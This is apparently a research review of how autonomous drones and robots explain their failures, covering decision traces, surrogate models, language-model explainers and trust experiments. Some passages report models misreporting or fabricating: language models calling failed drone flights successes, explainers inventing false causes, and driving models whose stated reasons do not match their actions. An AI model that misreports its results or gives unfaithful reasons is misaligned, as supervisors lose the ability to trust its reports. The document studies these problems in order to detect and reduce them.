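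A dry run uses the vehicle's current beliefs. If the wind drops and the supervisor asks at 11:41 why the drone can't deliver, the dry run may show that it now can. This helps the supervisor decide what to do next, but it doesn't show whether turning back at 11:39 was right. To check that, the software would have to restore the vehicle's beliefs from 11:39.

A trace is faithful if each component writes its entry at the moment it decides, but it misses any decision that bypasses it. For example, if a failsafe in the autopilot turns the drone round without informing the mission software, the trace will show the change of course but not the reason for it. The architecture has only been designed, so nobody has measured how well it works.

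Without the airspeed sensor, the trace ends at "28 Wh/km instead of 18" because the drone has no data on the cause. If a designer had written a rule that adds a belief in a headwind whenever energy use is too high, the report would give a cause that the drone never sensed, but an investigator could at least see that no wind reading supports it. The architecture has no specific way to express uncertainty, although the Explainer could store a confidence level with each belief.

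### Fitting a readable model to software that nobody can read

The two methods above need access to the vehicle's reasoning. A manufacturer may keep its code secret, or the vehicle may run on a neural network with no readable goals. In either case, engineers can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the vehicle's behaviour, and read the reasons from that.

In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built their surrogate from an expert's commentary on videos of underwater missions. The expert explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why, and the team turned the explanations into a decision tree for MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators. When an operator asks a why-question, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history and lists every reason that fits. It rates its confidence in each as high (above 80%), medium (40–80%) or low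 (below 40%).

In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. The first answer about the pharmacy's drone might be that it is either protecting its battery reserve or avoiding a closed area.

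Listing both possibilities gives the operator something to check, but informal feedback suggested that expressing doubt might lower users' confidence in the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left open whether to list all possible reasons or only near-certain ones. They also didn't measure how often the reasons were right. The confidence levels cover only the reasons the expert mentioned. If the expert never mentioned cargo doors, the software could report a headwind with high confidence when the actual cause was a loose door.

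*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) learns the tree from data instead. The software records a marine vehicle's state, including its battery, position and objectives, and what the vehicle does in that state. It then fits a tree of rules that predict the behaviour. When the behaviour changes, the software finds the matching path through the tree and reduces it to a behaviour, a cause and a time, such as "return / reserve too low / 11:39". A language generator turns this into a sentence.

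In the 2023 version, Gavriilidis and colleagues trained the tree on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. It predicted the vehicle's behaviour correctly about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% on 1,331 records from the river trial in Boston. The trial may have been easier, since it left out one of the behaviours that the tree had confused in simulation.

Both figures measure how well the tree predicts what the vehicle does, not how well it explains why. Suppose that in the training data, drones turned back to save energy only on windy days. The tree might learn the rule "return if the wind exceeds 15 km/h". This rule would predict those flights perfectly but give the wrong reason for them, and nobody would see the error until a drone with a worn battery turned back on a calm day.

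The 2023 tree also produced a false explanation in one mission, because a progress value was misleading after a survey had begun. The researchers suspected that several of the tree's errors came from an internal state missing from their data. They also looked for causes with Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The tree had used three inputs to reach the false explanation, but the Shapley values attributed it entirely to one, so even a model simple enough to read can have two different explanations for the same prediction.

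A low-battery diversion would have been worse, because battery level was an input in 2022 but not in 2023. The five inputs in 2023 covered only the plan, the objective, progress and obstacles, so if a vehicle turned back to save its battery, that tree would have to attribute the behaviour to one of those. A surrogate has no built-in way to detect that the real cause is missing from its inputs. Its confidence comes from how often similar records led to the same behaviour in training, so it can be high in situations the training data misrepresented.

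### Having a language model write the account

A later thesis on the same problem, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, found that language models could also approximate a vehicle's decision-making satisfactorily. They can read logs in almost any format and answer follow-up questions, but their explanations may include events that never happened.

In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), a language-model agent read seven flight logs from simulated drones and identified the sensor failure that the researchers had injected into each. In one log, it linked a sudden jump in altitude at 150 seconds to the barometer. This is promising, but every log contained a failure, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would blame a sensor in a healthy drone.

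In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a home-assistance robot. They set up 20 situations, such as a blocked route or a person who refuses to help, and varied the instructions and questions to get 180 explanations from each of three systems. One system gave all the logs to a single language model. Another had a specialised explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or planning, and a language model that merged their answers. The third, HEXAR, used the same explainers but picked only the one that fitted the question, starting with any part that had failed. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

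| System | Found the root cause | Included a false fact | Root cause and no false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| HEXAR: one chosen explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% |

In one situation, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged system also said that the robot's plan had been wrong, which was false. Irrelevant material seems to make a language model more likely to invent false explanations. All three systems used a fairly small model that runs on a home graphics card, so a larger one might do better with the full logs. For the drone, Love and colleagues' result suggests sending the question to an energy explainer that sees only the battery, speed and wind data.

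A model can also miss causes that it could have found in the data. The agent in *RAIDER* (2025) runs checks on a robot's situation before it explains a problem, and 88.83% of its explanations were correct. In 47.4% of the incorrect ones, it had skipped a necessary check, and in another 26.3% it had the information but drew the wrong conclusion. The drone would make the first kind of mistake if it never compared airspeed with ground speed.

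Giving the model the robot's own records as well as pictures helps it explain failures. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that uses information from the robot's modules. The system explained every test failure in which the robot couldn't locate an object, and 78.79% of those caused by errors in the robot's stored representation of the situation. A vision-language model without that information did considerably worse.

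*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model uses a driving simulator to test what would have happened if a car had turned at a certain moment, or if another car had not been there. After several rounds, it writes an explanation. A version for drones could simulate the flight with and without the headwind. The drone would land with 48 Wh left with the headwind and 168 Wh without it, which would show that the wind makes it miss the reserve.

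AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% across ten driving scenarios and five language models. Another language model judged the explanations, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with known causes. The answers also depend on the simulator. A simulator that leaves out the tailwind on the way home will produce a forecast that is too pessimistic, and one without a cargo door can't test whether the door was loose.

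Language models can even get the outcome wrong. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly drones, mostly in simulation. Of 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those, the model had misread a true message, most often the word "success", which meant only that the drone had accepted a command to move. In 34, no message supported the claim. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the part of the system that holds the mission's state must be the one to report whether the mission is complete.

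In most of these systems, the language model describes decisions it didn't make. Its explanations are faithful only if the logs contain the cause and the model doesn't go beyond what they record. A developer can make faithful explanations more likely by requiring the model to cite a log entry for every claim and having ordinary software check that the entry exists and contains the stated values.

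### When the driving model states its own reasons

Some recent driving systems seem to avoid this problem because the same model writes the reason and plans the movement. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a path for the car. A developer might want to copy that sentence into the report.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the text. They kept the images the same, changed the meaning of the text, and measured how much further the path moved than when they reworded the text without changing its meaning. In Alpamayo-1.5, the model that responded most consistently to changes in meaning, those changes had only 14–19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras.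 Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to losing the text altogether than to most changes in its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars moved in the direction stated in the text. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from the dataset used for Alpamayo. The test may misjudge small movements because it considers only which side the path ends on. For example, a car that nudges left on a road that bends right would count as a mismatch.

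AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the text's meaning barely changes the path, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the model decided the way the text describes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain why. If a model decides through its stated steps, each step must fit the one before, so a contradiction shows that the account is unfaithful. But a consistent account can also be unfaithful, because the model may have decided some other way.

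They also found, in 200 scenes, that extra training often improved a model's planned path even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to reward reasoning that fits the scene and the action. This raised their faithfulness score, which still measures consistency, by 4% over one existing method and 18% over another.

If the pharmacy's drone ran on such a model, it might output "strong headwind, returning to base" when the falling battery percentage alone had caused the turn. Engineers could test this by replaying the flight with the wind removed and the battery readings unchanged. Until they have done so, the report should label the sentence as the model's explanation and use the logs to identify the cause.

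### Why "cause unknown" is the second-best answer

The best report gives the right cause. If the vehicle can't establish the cause, it should report that the cause is unknown. Suppose a headwind stops a delivery drone, and the drone wrongly reports a worn battery. It will probably get a new battery and fly back into the same headwind. If it reports "cause unknown" instead, the dispatcher has a reason to send the parcel by road, which works whether the problem was the wind or the drone's cargo door.

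Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put numbers on this choice. They take a correct repair to cost 1 unit, a wrong repair followed by the correct one to cost 11, and a question to a person to cost 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the average costs are:

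- $11 - 10p$ if it acts on its diagnosis;
- $6 - 1.5p$ if it asks first.

Asking has a lower average penalty than acting when $p$ is below about 0.59. For a robot that is right 31% of the time, the average penalty is 7.9 units for acting and 5.5 for asking. Admitting ignorance is therefore much worse than knowing the cause, but better than acting on a poor guess. The penalties are invented, and changing them changes the threshold. If each question carried a penalty of 10 units, asking would never be worthwhile.

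Pathak and Krishna simulated a robot arm that drops objects because its grip is weak, the object is heavy or the surface is slippery. Software trained on the arm's force readings identified the cause 99% of the time, while no method using camera images got above 55%. Part of that gap exists because the simulator's images don't show weight or friction. Pathak and Krishna then showed the images to six open vision-language models. When the models had to name a cause, most were right 31% of the time, and none beat the 40% they would have scored by always guessing the most common cause.

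Adding a ten-line text summary of the force readings raised four of the six models above that level, to between 46% and 54%. The drone's missing airspeed sensor poses the same problem. A better language model can't recover a reading that nobody took, but giving the model an unused reading from another part of the vehicle may help.

The models were also bad at recognising what they didn't know. Some chose the option "cannot be determined" almost every time, but this apparent caution sometimes depended on the option's place in the list. Moving it from last to first reduced how often they chose it from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way. For dropped objects, one model always stated a confidence of 50 out of 100, and another always stated 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

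These were fairly small models, but using a more capable model doesn't seem to be a simple fix. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would decline robot tasks when it lacked the necessary information. Larger versions did little better than smaller ones, and letting the model reason for longer made it decline less often. It frequently invented objects or assumed that the robot could find them. In a similar example from *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), an agent answered that a person in a white shirt had carried out a repair, although the images contained no evidence of this.

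The decision to report an unknown cause should therefore come from rules outside the language model. Engineers can list which causes each set of sensors can distinguish, and test how often the diagnosis is right for each kind of failure. If the airspeed sensor is missing, the software should not allow "headwind" as a confirmed cause, however sure the model sounds. A vehicle that always reports an unknown cause would be useless too, so the report should include what the checks have ruled out and what would settle the question:

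> Drone 14 turned back at 11:39 because it would have landed below its battery reserve after delivering. It was using 28 Wh/km instead of 18. The cause is unknown. It could be a headwind or extra drag, and the drone has no airspeed sensor to tell them apart. The parcel's weight matched the order and the battery readings were steady. Please compare the wind at base with the forecast now, and check the cargo door when the drone lands.

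The first sentence is certain even though the cause isn't, because it comes from the rule that turned the drone round.

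## Which content helps people understand a failure and trust the vehicle to the right degree?

When a vehicle can identify why its plan failed, its designers must still decide how much of the reason it should report. The pharmacy's drone could report only that it turned back, that a headwind made it turn back, or everything it did between take-off and the turn. Researchers have compared such reports by showing people a robot that fails or does something unexpected, varying the accompanying text or speech, and asking how much they trust the robot. Some researchers also ask them what went wrong.

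The results conflict. In one experiment, people trusted a robot less after it silently changed route, but not if it explained the change in a sentence. In another, people who read a full explanation of a drone's behaviour were less sure that it had acted correctly than those who read none.

### Giving the cause, or only the sequence of events

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) tested context and history separately, using 238 sets of responses from people recruited online. Participants watched seven videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two videos showed successful missions, for practice, and five showed failures. After each video, participants picked what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they read the robot's explanation and answered again, so the researchers could measure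 how much the explanation changed each answer.

Each participant saw one of five styles of explanation. The table gives the wording for a robot with a low battery.

| Style | Low-battery wording | Effect on identifying the fault | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Restates the goal of moving from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| Action only | "I could not navigate on my planned path to my destination" | Slightly worse, but not significantly | Little change |
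| Action and context | Adds "because I had been working hard previously and was low on power" | Better | Higher |
| Action and history | The robot departed, was following its path, "slowed to a stop" and could not continue | Slightly worse, but not significantly | Higher |
| Action, context and history | Gives the whole sequence and the low power | Better | Higher |

Context helped partly because "low on power" nearly gives away the answer. The result for history without context is more worrying, because those participants became more confident although they were no better at identifying the fault. For the pharmacy's drone, the equivalent would be "I left base, flew towards the customer, slowed down over the river and turned back." A supervisor who already suspects a worn battery could feel well informed after reading that and order a new one, even though the message doesn't include the reason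 the drone turned back.

On the questionnaire at the end, participants' trust was highest with context and history together, and significantly higher than with the control text or the action alone. Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust as long as the explanation also includes context, but they report no significant difference in trust between context with history and context without it. The case for including the cause is therefore much stronger than the case for adding the history, which lengthens the low-battery message from 21 words to 45.

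A later experiment suggests that people don't always trust a robot more when it gives a specific cause for a mistake than when it gives a vague one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot in a university laboratory. The robot made a deliberate mistake in three of the puzzles. It either ignored the mistake, admitted that something might have gone wrong, or gave the cause, such as "I didn't fully close my gripper".

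When the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the mistake. Admitting the mistake vaguely did not lead to significantly less trust than giving the specific cause. When the robot only froze for 15 seconds, what it said afterwards made no significant difference.

Both messages included an apology, and the robot that gave the cause also corrected its misplaced or missed pieces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content. The corrections should have favoured the specific message, so its lack of a clear advantage is more surprising. But the participants were at the table and could see the piece in the wrong place. A supervisor several kilometres from a drone can't see its mistake in the same way, so a specific cause probably helps them more. Tabatabaei and colleagues also didn't test whether people knew what had gone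 wrong, which is where Robb and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

### Explaining an unexpected route

The robots in those two experiments were failing. A vehicle that takes a different route may be working well, but an observer can't always tell.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly university students, in a computer-simulated military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a set time. On the way, they counted coloured barrels that might be bombs. The researchers showed them the route in advance and told them to follow it strictly, because the helicopter pilot was relying on it. In a training run, the robot kept to the route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the real mission, it turned off early, at a point where the participant couldn't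 see the river.

The robot was silent throughout for half of the participants. For the others, it gave short status reports and, at the turn, a reason: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a 7-point scale at four moments during the mission.

Trust in the silent robot fell after the turn, while trust in the explaining robot stayed stable. The gap was 1.2 points just after the turn and 1.0 point shortly before the end. Half of each group then read on screen that the robot had arrived two minutes early, and the other half read that quicksand had blocked the riverbed and the mission had failed. After this, trust in the explaining robot was still 0.8 points higher.

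The outcome had a larger effect. People who got the good outcome rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people who got the bad one. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the effect of a failed mission, but the effect of the outcome did not depend significantly on whether the robot had explained itself. Ratings did not differ significantly between the silent robot that succeeded and the explaining robot that failed.

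The explanation raised ratings of ability and integrity but had no clear effect on ratings of benevolence. This is unsurprising, because the robot and the participant had the same goal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an explanation would affect a customer whose parcel was late because the drone went to help somebody else.

One weakness is that only the explaining robot spoke. Kox and colleagues point out that the spoken updates made no difference in the training run, when the robot kept to the plan, so people didn't simply trust a talking robot more. But the robot announced the right turn as well as the reason for it, and perhaps the announcement alone would have been enough. A third group that heard only the announcement could have settled this.

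*Explanations and trust* (Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, 2023) provides some evidence that the reason matters. In the study, 148 people watched online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and later left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four explanation conditions in the debriefing after the deviation.

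Trust and ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity all fell after the deviation. Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. The explanations that best limited the fall in trust gave the reason for the deviation and showed that the robot was aware of its surroundings. For the pharmacy drone, that would mean reporting the 20 km/h headwind it measured, not just that it chose a safer option.

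Trust may fall further when the robot puts someone else's needs ahead of its teammate's. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a robot that declines a teammate's command because it has revised its priorities, for instance to help a bystander. The teammate, who can't see the whole situation, may doubt that the robot still shares the team's goals. An explanation may help, but the experiment by Kox and colleagues can't show whether one sentence would be enough, because their robot was still serving its partner's goal.

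### When an explanation lowers confidence

Winikoff's algorithm for deriving reasons from a vehicle's goals can produce a full explanation or a shorter, contrastive one. To compare them, Winikoff recruited people online and kept 104 of 161 responses after removing inattentive and inconsistent ones. About a third of these participants read full explanations, a third read contrastive ones and a third read none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

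People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a 5-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with medians between 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. But among people who read no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those for either type of explanation.

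After each scenario, participants also said whether the system had done what it should. At the end of the survey, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

| Scenario | Which version people preferred | Who was more confident that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Contrastive group, compared with full |
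| 2. Robot mixes by hand because it has no mixer | Contrastive | Contrastive group, compared with full |
| 3. Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | Full | Group with no explanation, compared with full |
| 4. Drone with a low battery heads for a charging station | Full | Group with no explanation, compared with full |
| 5. Drone hands supplies to a rescuer | No significant preference | No significant difference |
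| 6. Drone flies to a depot to collect supplies | Opinions split | No significant difference |

Of the six scenarios, Scenario 4 is the closest to a failed delivery. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The full explanation gave four reasons: the battery was low, the drone had a goal of supporting search and rescue, it was not at the charging station, and it had received no new requests. People who read these reasons were less sure that the drone had acted correctly than people who read only a description of the situation and what the drone did.

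People preferred the full explanation even though it lowered confidence, but their only alternative was the contrastive version, which was especially poor because it left out the low battery. Someone may also value an explanation because it exposes a decision they disagree with. The drone had abandoned a rescuer, and some readers may have thought it should have found another solution.

The statistical evidence for this finding is fairly weak. The p-values for scenarios 3 and 4, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, were 0.010 and 0.012. Winikoff adjusted them for comparing three groups, but the survey also tested six scenarios. A strict correction for that would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither result would meet. The evidence for a difference in trust between contrastive and full explanations is weaker still for the drone (p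 = 0.042) but stronger for the pancake robot (p = 0.009). These results are a good reason to test an explanation on people before using it, but they don't show that full explanations generally do harm.

### How many reasons to give, and in what detail

An explanation can be long because it gives many reasons or because it describes each one at length. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) separated the two using MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles that lists possible reasons with a confidence level for each. The 21 participants, who all worked with software for such vehicles, each watched three videos in which an operator questioned the system, for example about why a vehicle was spiralling upwards.

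Seven people saw several detailed reasons, seven saw one detailed reason, and seven saw several brief reasons. For example, one detailed reason was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of its data. The brief version was only that it was getting a GPS fix.

| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
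| Helped me understand what the vehicle was doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Helped me understand how such vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust (%) | 77 | 68 | 72 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons were rated highest for understanding, the only measure on which the differences were statistically significant. People rated how much they thought they had learned, but nobody tested their knowledge. The researchers also appear to have pooled each person's ratings of the three videos as if they were independent, which overstates the evidence from seven people per group.

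The second video shows a danger of giving only one reason. The most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second. The new answer was no great surprise if the system had listed both possibilities from the start, but it seemed to contradict the first answer if the system had given only one. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower trust in the one-reason group. However, that group's ratings for understanding how such vehicles work rose from video to video and ended up the highest of the three groups, so a single reason may be enough when there is less urgency.

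A brief report should still give the reason for a failure, not just its category. In *REX* (2024), a robot resolved conflicts on its own and then explained what it had done. Participants trusted it more when the explanation included the reasoning behind the conflict and the repair than when it named only the type of conflict. For the pharmacy's drone, "energy problem" is a category, "a headwind is using too much energy" is a brief reason, and the watt-hours per kilometre are detail. The supervisor needs at least the brief reason and should be able to ask for the detail.

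*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested messages of no more than eight words. A robot dog led 12 people along a hallway while a language model described its movements. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. In the first version, the robot mentioned only obstacles, and in the second, it mentioned obstacles and its planned path. Both versions gave a message every three seconds. The third version also covered obstacles and path, but gave a message every two seconds and used a longer stretch of camera images.

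Reporting obstacles and the path every three seconds received the highest average satisfaction score, 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for obstacles alone and 3.26 for the more frequent version. Only the difference from the more frequent version was significant after correction. Participants liked hearing about an obstacle and then what the robot would do about it, which prepared them for the next movement. A failure message can similarly give a reason and a plan in just eight words, as in "Headwind too strong, returning to base by 11:45."

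The right amount of detail also depended on the listener. Some sighted participants wanted exact distances, while the two blind and visually impaired participants preferred words such as "near". Sighted participants found the frequent messages excessive, but these two did not report being overloaded. Two people are too few to show what blind people in general want, but the differences are a reason to let people adjust the messages.

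### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ in what people already knew when they read the explanation. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the river was out of sight, so the robot's sentence gave participants new information. In *REX*, the robot repaired its plan without the user's knowledge, and participants found its reasoning helpful for understanding what it had done. But every participant in Winikoff's survey first read a description of the situation, which in scenario 4 included the low battery. The "no explanation" group therefore already knew the most important reason, and the full explanation mostly added obvious or irrelevant information.

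Winikoff cites a similar result from 2019, when Kaptein and colleagues studied a health-support system for children with diabetes. Explanations made participants less likely to follow its recommendations, and the researchers suspected this was because the explanations repeated what people already knew. A fleet supervisor's screen already displays the battery level, so an explanation that repeats it adds little, but the screen doesn't show the headwind or the energy that a delivery would need.

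It also matters whether the behaviour looked wrong. Kox and colleagues told people to keep strictly to the route, so when the robot left it without saying anything, that looked like a mistake. During the training run, when nothing looked wrong, the robot's updates had no effect on trust. Most of Winikoff's scenarios are closer to the training run. A robot doesn't need to justify taking ingredients out of a cupboard to make pancakes, and if it gives several reasons, a reader may wonder what they have missed.

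This supports the approach of Agrawal and colleagues, who ask designers to decide in advance which situations call for an explanation. A drone that lands where and when the supervisor expected should send at most a status report.

People's expectations of the robot may also matter. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) found that explanations from the robot Pepper barely changed people's attitudes after a failure, and concluded that a good explanation can make a particular difference when expectations are already low. A result from one robot may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a drone that people see only as a dot on a map.

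Some of the contrastive explanations also had the wrong foil. In scenario 3, the software assumed people would wonder why the robot hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it. The contrastive explanation was therefore that the robot had a spatula, and it left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks this may be why people preferred the full version.

In scenario 4, the foil was charging the battery. Someone who has just read that the drone agreed to guide a rescuer is more likely to wonder why it isn't doing so. Neither version answers that question properly. The full one mentions the low battery, but not whether the drone could have guided the rescuer first, how long charging would take or whether another drone could help. A better explanation might be:

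> I'm going to charge instead of guiding the rescuer because my battery would run out before we reached the casualty. I can be back in 20 minutes. Please send another drone if the rescuer can't wait.

Winikoff's comparison therefore tests both the contrastive form and the software's choice of foil. Contrastive explanations with a well-chosen foil may have benefits that a trust rating doesn't measure. Winikoff mentions a 2021 study of autonomous driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

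Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Length alone can't account for the conflict, because the full explanation in scenario 4 has 31 words, while the explanation that earned the most trust from Robb and colleagues' participants has 45. The 45-word explanation is a story about a single failure, with little else in it. The 31-word one is a list of conditions from the software's goal tree, and the reader has to work out which of them matter. Some conditions are also confusing. In scenarios 5 and 6, the full explanation includes a task to guide the rescuer, even though the drone is delivering supplies. An editor could shorten such a list by cutting the irrelevant reasons, which a contrastive explanation is meant to do automatically.

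Finally, the studies tested different kinds of readers. Most of Robb and colleagues' evidence for adding context, and all of the evidence from Winikoff and from Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, comes from people recruited or tested online, not from operators. Robb and colleagues warn that experts might find their longer explanations too wordy, and the underwater-vehicle specialists who tested MIRIAM did favour brief reasons. These specialists already knew why a survey needs a GPS fix, so that detail added nothing for them, but a customer would need it explained.

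But the experts and lay people also saw different vehicles, failures and wordings, so the contrast between the two groups is only suggestive. A fair test would give both groups the same explanations. Until someone runs it, it makes more sense for a fleet operator to try several wordings on its own supervisors than to copy the one that worked best with the public.

### More trust is not always better trust

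Most of these experiments treat higher trust as a success, whether or not the robot deserved it. Robb and colleagues' robot failed in five of its seven missions whatever style of explanation it gave, yet the group that read both context and history trusted it most. Their extra trust may have been justified, because a robot that can identify its own faults is easier to work with, but the questionnaire can't show whether they trusted it too much.

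In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, some of the extra trust was clearly misplaced. For people who got the bad outcome, the robot's stated reason was partly false, because the riverbed hadn't dried up completely. Until they learned this, the explanation had kept their trust stable, just as it had for people whose robot was right. They couldn't have known it was false, because they heard the same words as the other group and couldn't see the river. They had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have stopped a bad decision.

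Average trust can be misleading. Suppose supervisors accept or reject each decision a drone makes. A reassuring explanation would make them accept more decisions, both right and wrong, while a revealing one would make them accept more right decisions and fewer wrong ones.

| Explanation | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Correct judgements if 80 of 100 decisions are right | Correct judgements if 40 of 100 are right |
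|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 56 | 48 |
| Reassuring | 80% | 80% | 68 | 44 |
| Revealing | 80% | 30% | 78 | 74 |

When 80 decisions are right, supervisors accept 80 decisions with the reassuring explanation and 70 with the revealing one. The reassuring explanation would therefore probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, although the revealing one leads to ten more correct judgements. With the less reliable drone, the reassuring explanation is worse than no explanation.

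*A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared general and specific explanations for passengers in driverless cars. Specificity alone had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt, but they felt less safe when specific explanations exposed many errors in the car's perception than when they exposed few.

A drop in confidence is appropriate if the errors are dangerous. But some may be minor, such as mistaking a van for a bus, which needn't affect whether the car brakes in time. A passenger who hears about every minor error could trust the car too little. It makes sense to tell passengers about errors that changed the car's decision, or could have, and to log the rest for engineers.

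How certain an explanation sounds can also distort trust. Both blind and visually impaired participants in Young and colleagues' experiment trusted the robot dog more because it sounded definite, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and the robot couldn't detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. If designers choose wording by how much people trust it, they will tend to choose wording that sounds certain, whether or not the diagnosis is reliable. It would be better to base the wording on how often the diagnosis has been right in tests.

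A revealing explanation also needs to include evidence that the reader could use to challenge it. Kox and colleagues' robot could have reported how it determined that the river was dry, when it had last checked, and whether it had tested the ground. Someone who heard "the water level is low, but I haven't checked whether the riverbed is firm" would have had a reason to ask to use the bridge.

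## When should the report come?

A vehicle can report before it acts, while it acts, after its plan has failed, or only when somebody asks. A warning that nobody had tested the riverbed could have helped prevent the failure only if it came before the robot got there. After that, it could only have helped explain the failure.

The pharmacy's drone turned back at 11:39. A report at 11:37 gives the supervisor two minutes to find it another place to land, but it relies on a forecast, and the wind may drop. A report at 11:39 explains the turn while the supervisor is looking at it. By 11:45 the drone is back at base, where a mechanic can check the cargo door and confirm the cause, but it is too late to change the flight. A drone that reports only when asked interrupts nobody, but a supervisor with thirty drones has to notice something odd before asking.

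### How a robot can report before it fails

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, which divides a task into smaller steps and records whether each one succeeds. An ordinary tree detects a problem only when a step fails. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) added "assumption checkers", extra nodes that test the conditions each step depends on. Some run continuously, for example to check that the camera is still sending new images while the robot looks for a screw. Others run just before or just after a step. When an assumption is false, the robot can name that assumption and the step it will prevent.

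The delivery drone's flight to the customer depends on using about 18 Wh/km. A checker monitoring that assumption would detect the headwind within about the first kilometre, long before any battery threshold triggered. But LeMasurier and colleagues placed their checkers by hand, so their robot could warn only about assumptions somebody had thought to list.

In a test of this idea, 186 people recruited online each watched three videos of a robot fetching a screw for a gearbox kit. An experimenter interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the parts tray out of reach. In one video the robot reported early, in another it reported after failing, and in the third it reported the failure without giving a reason.

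| | No reason given | Late report | Early report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "I could not complete my task" | The step that failed | The false assumption and the step it will prevent |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Correct diagnosis, tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Correct diagnosis, bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct diagnosis, bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

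The early reports look much better, but they also explained the cause better, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of timing. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard the late report thought the robot had failed to detect screws that were there. A late report that mentioned the empty bin might have prevented that mistake.

Even how people rate a report's timing seems to depend on its content. The robot gave its late report and its report without a reason at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the late report higher. One person complained that the robot had stood still for a long time and then given no explanation. People may be willing to wait longer for a message that tells them more.

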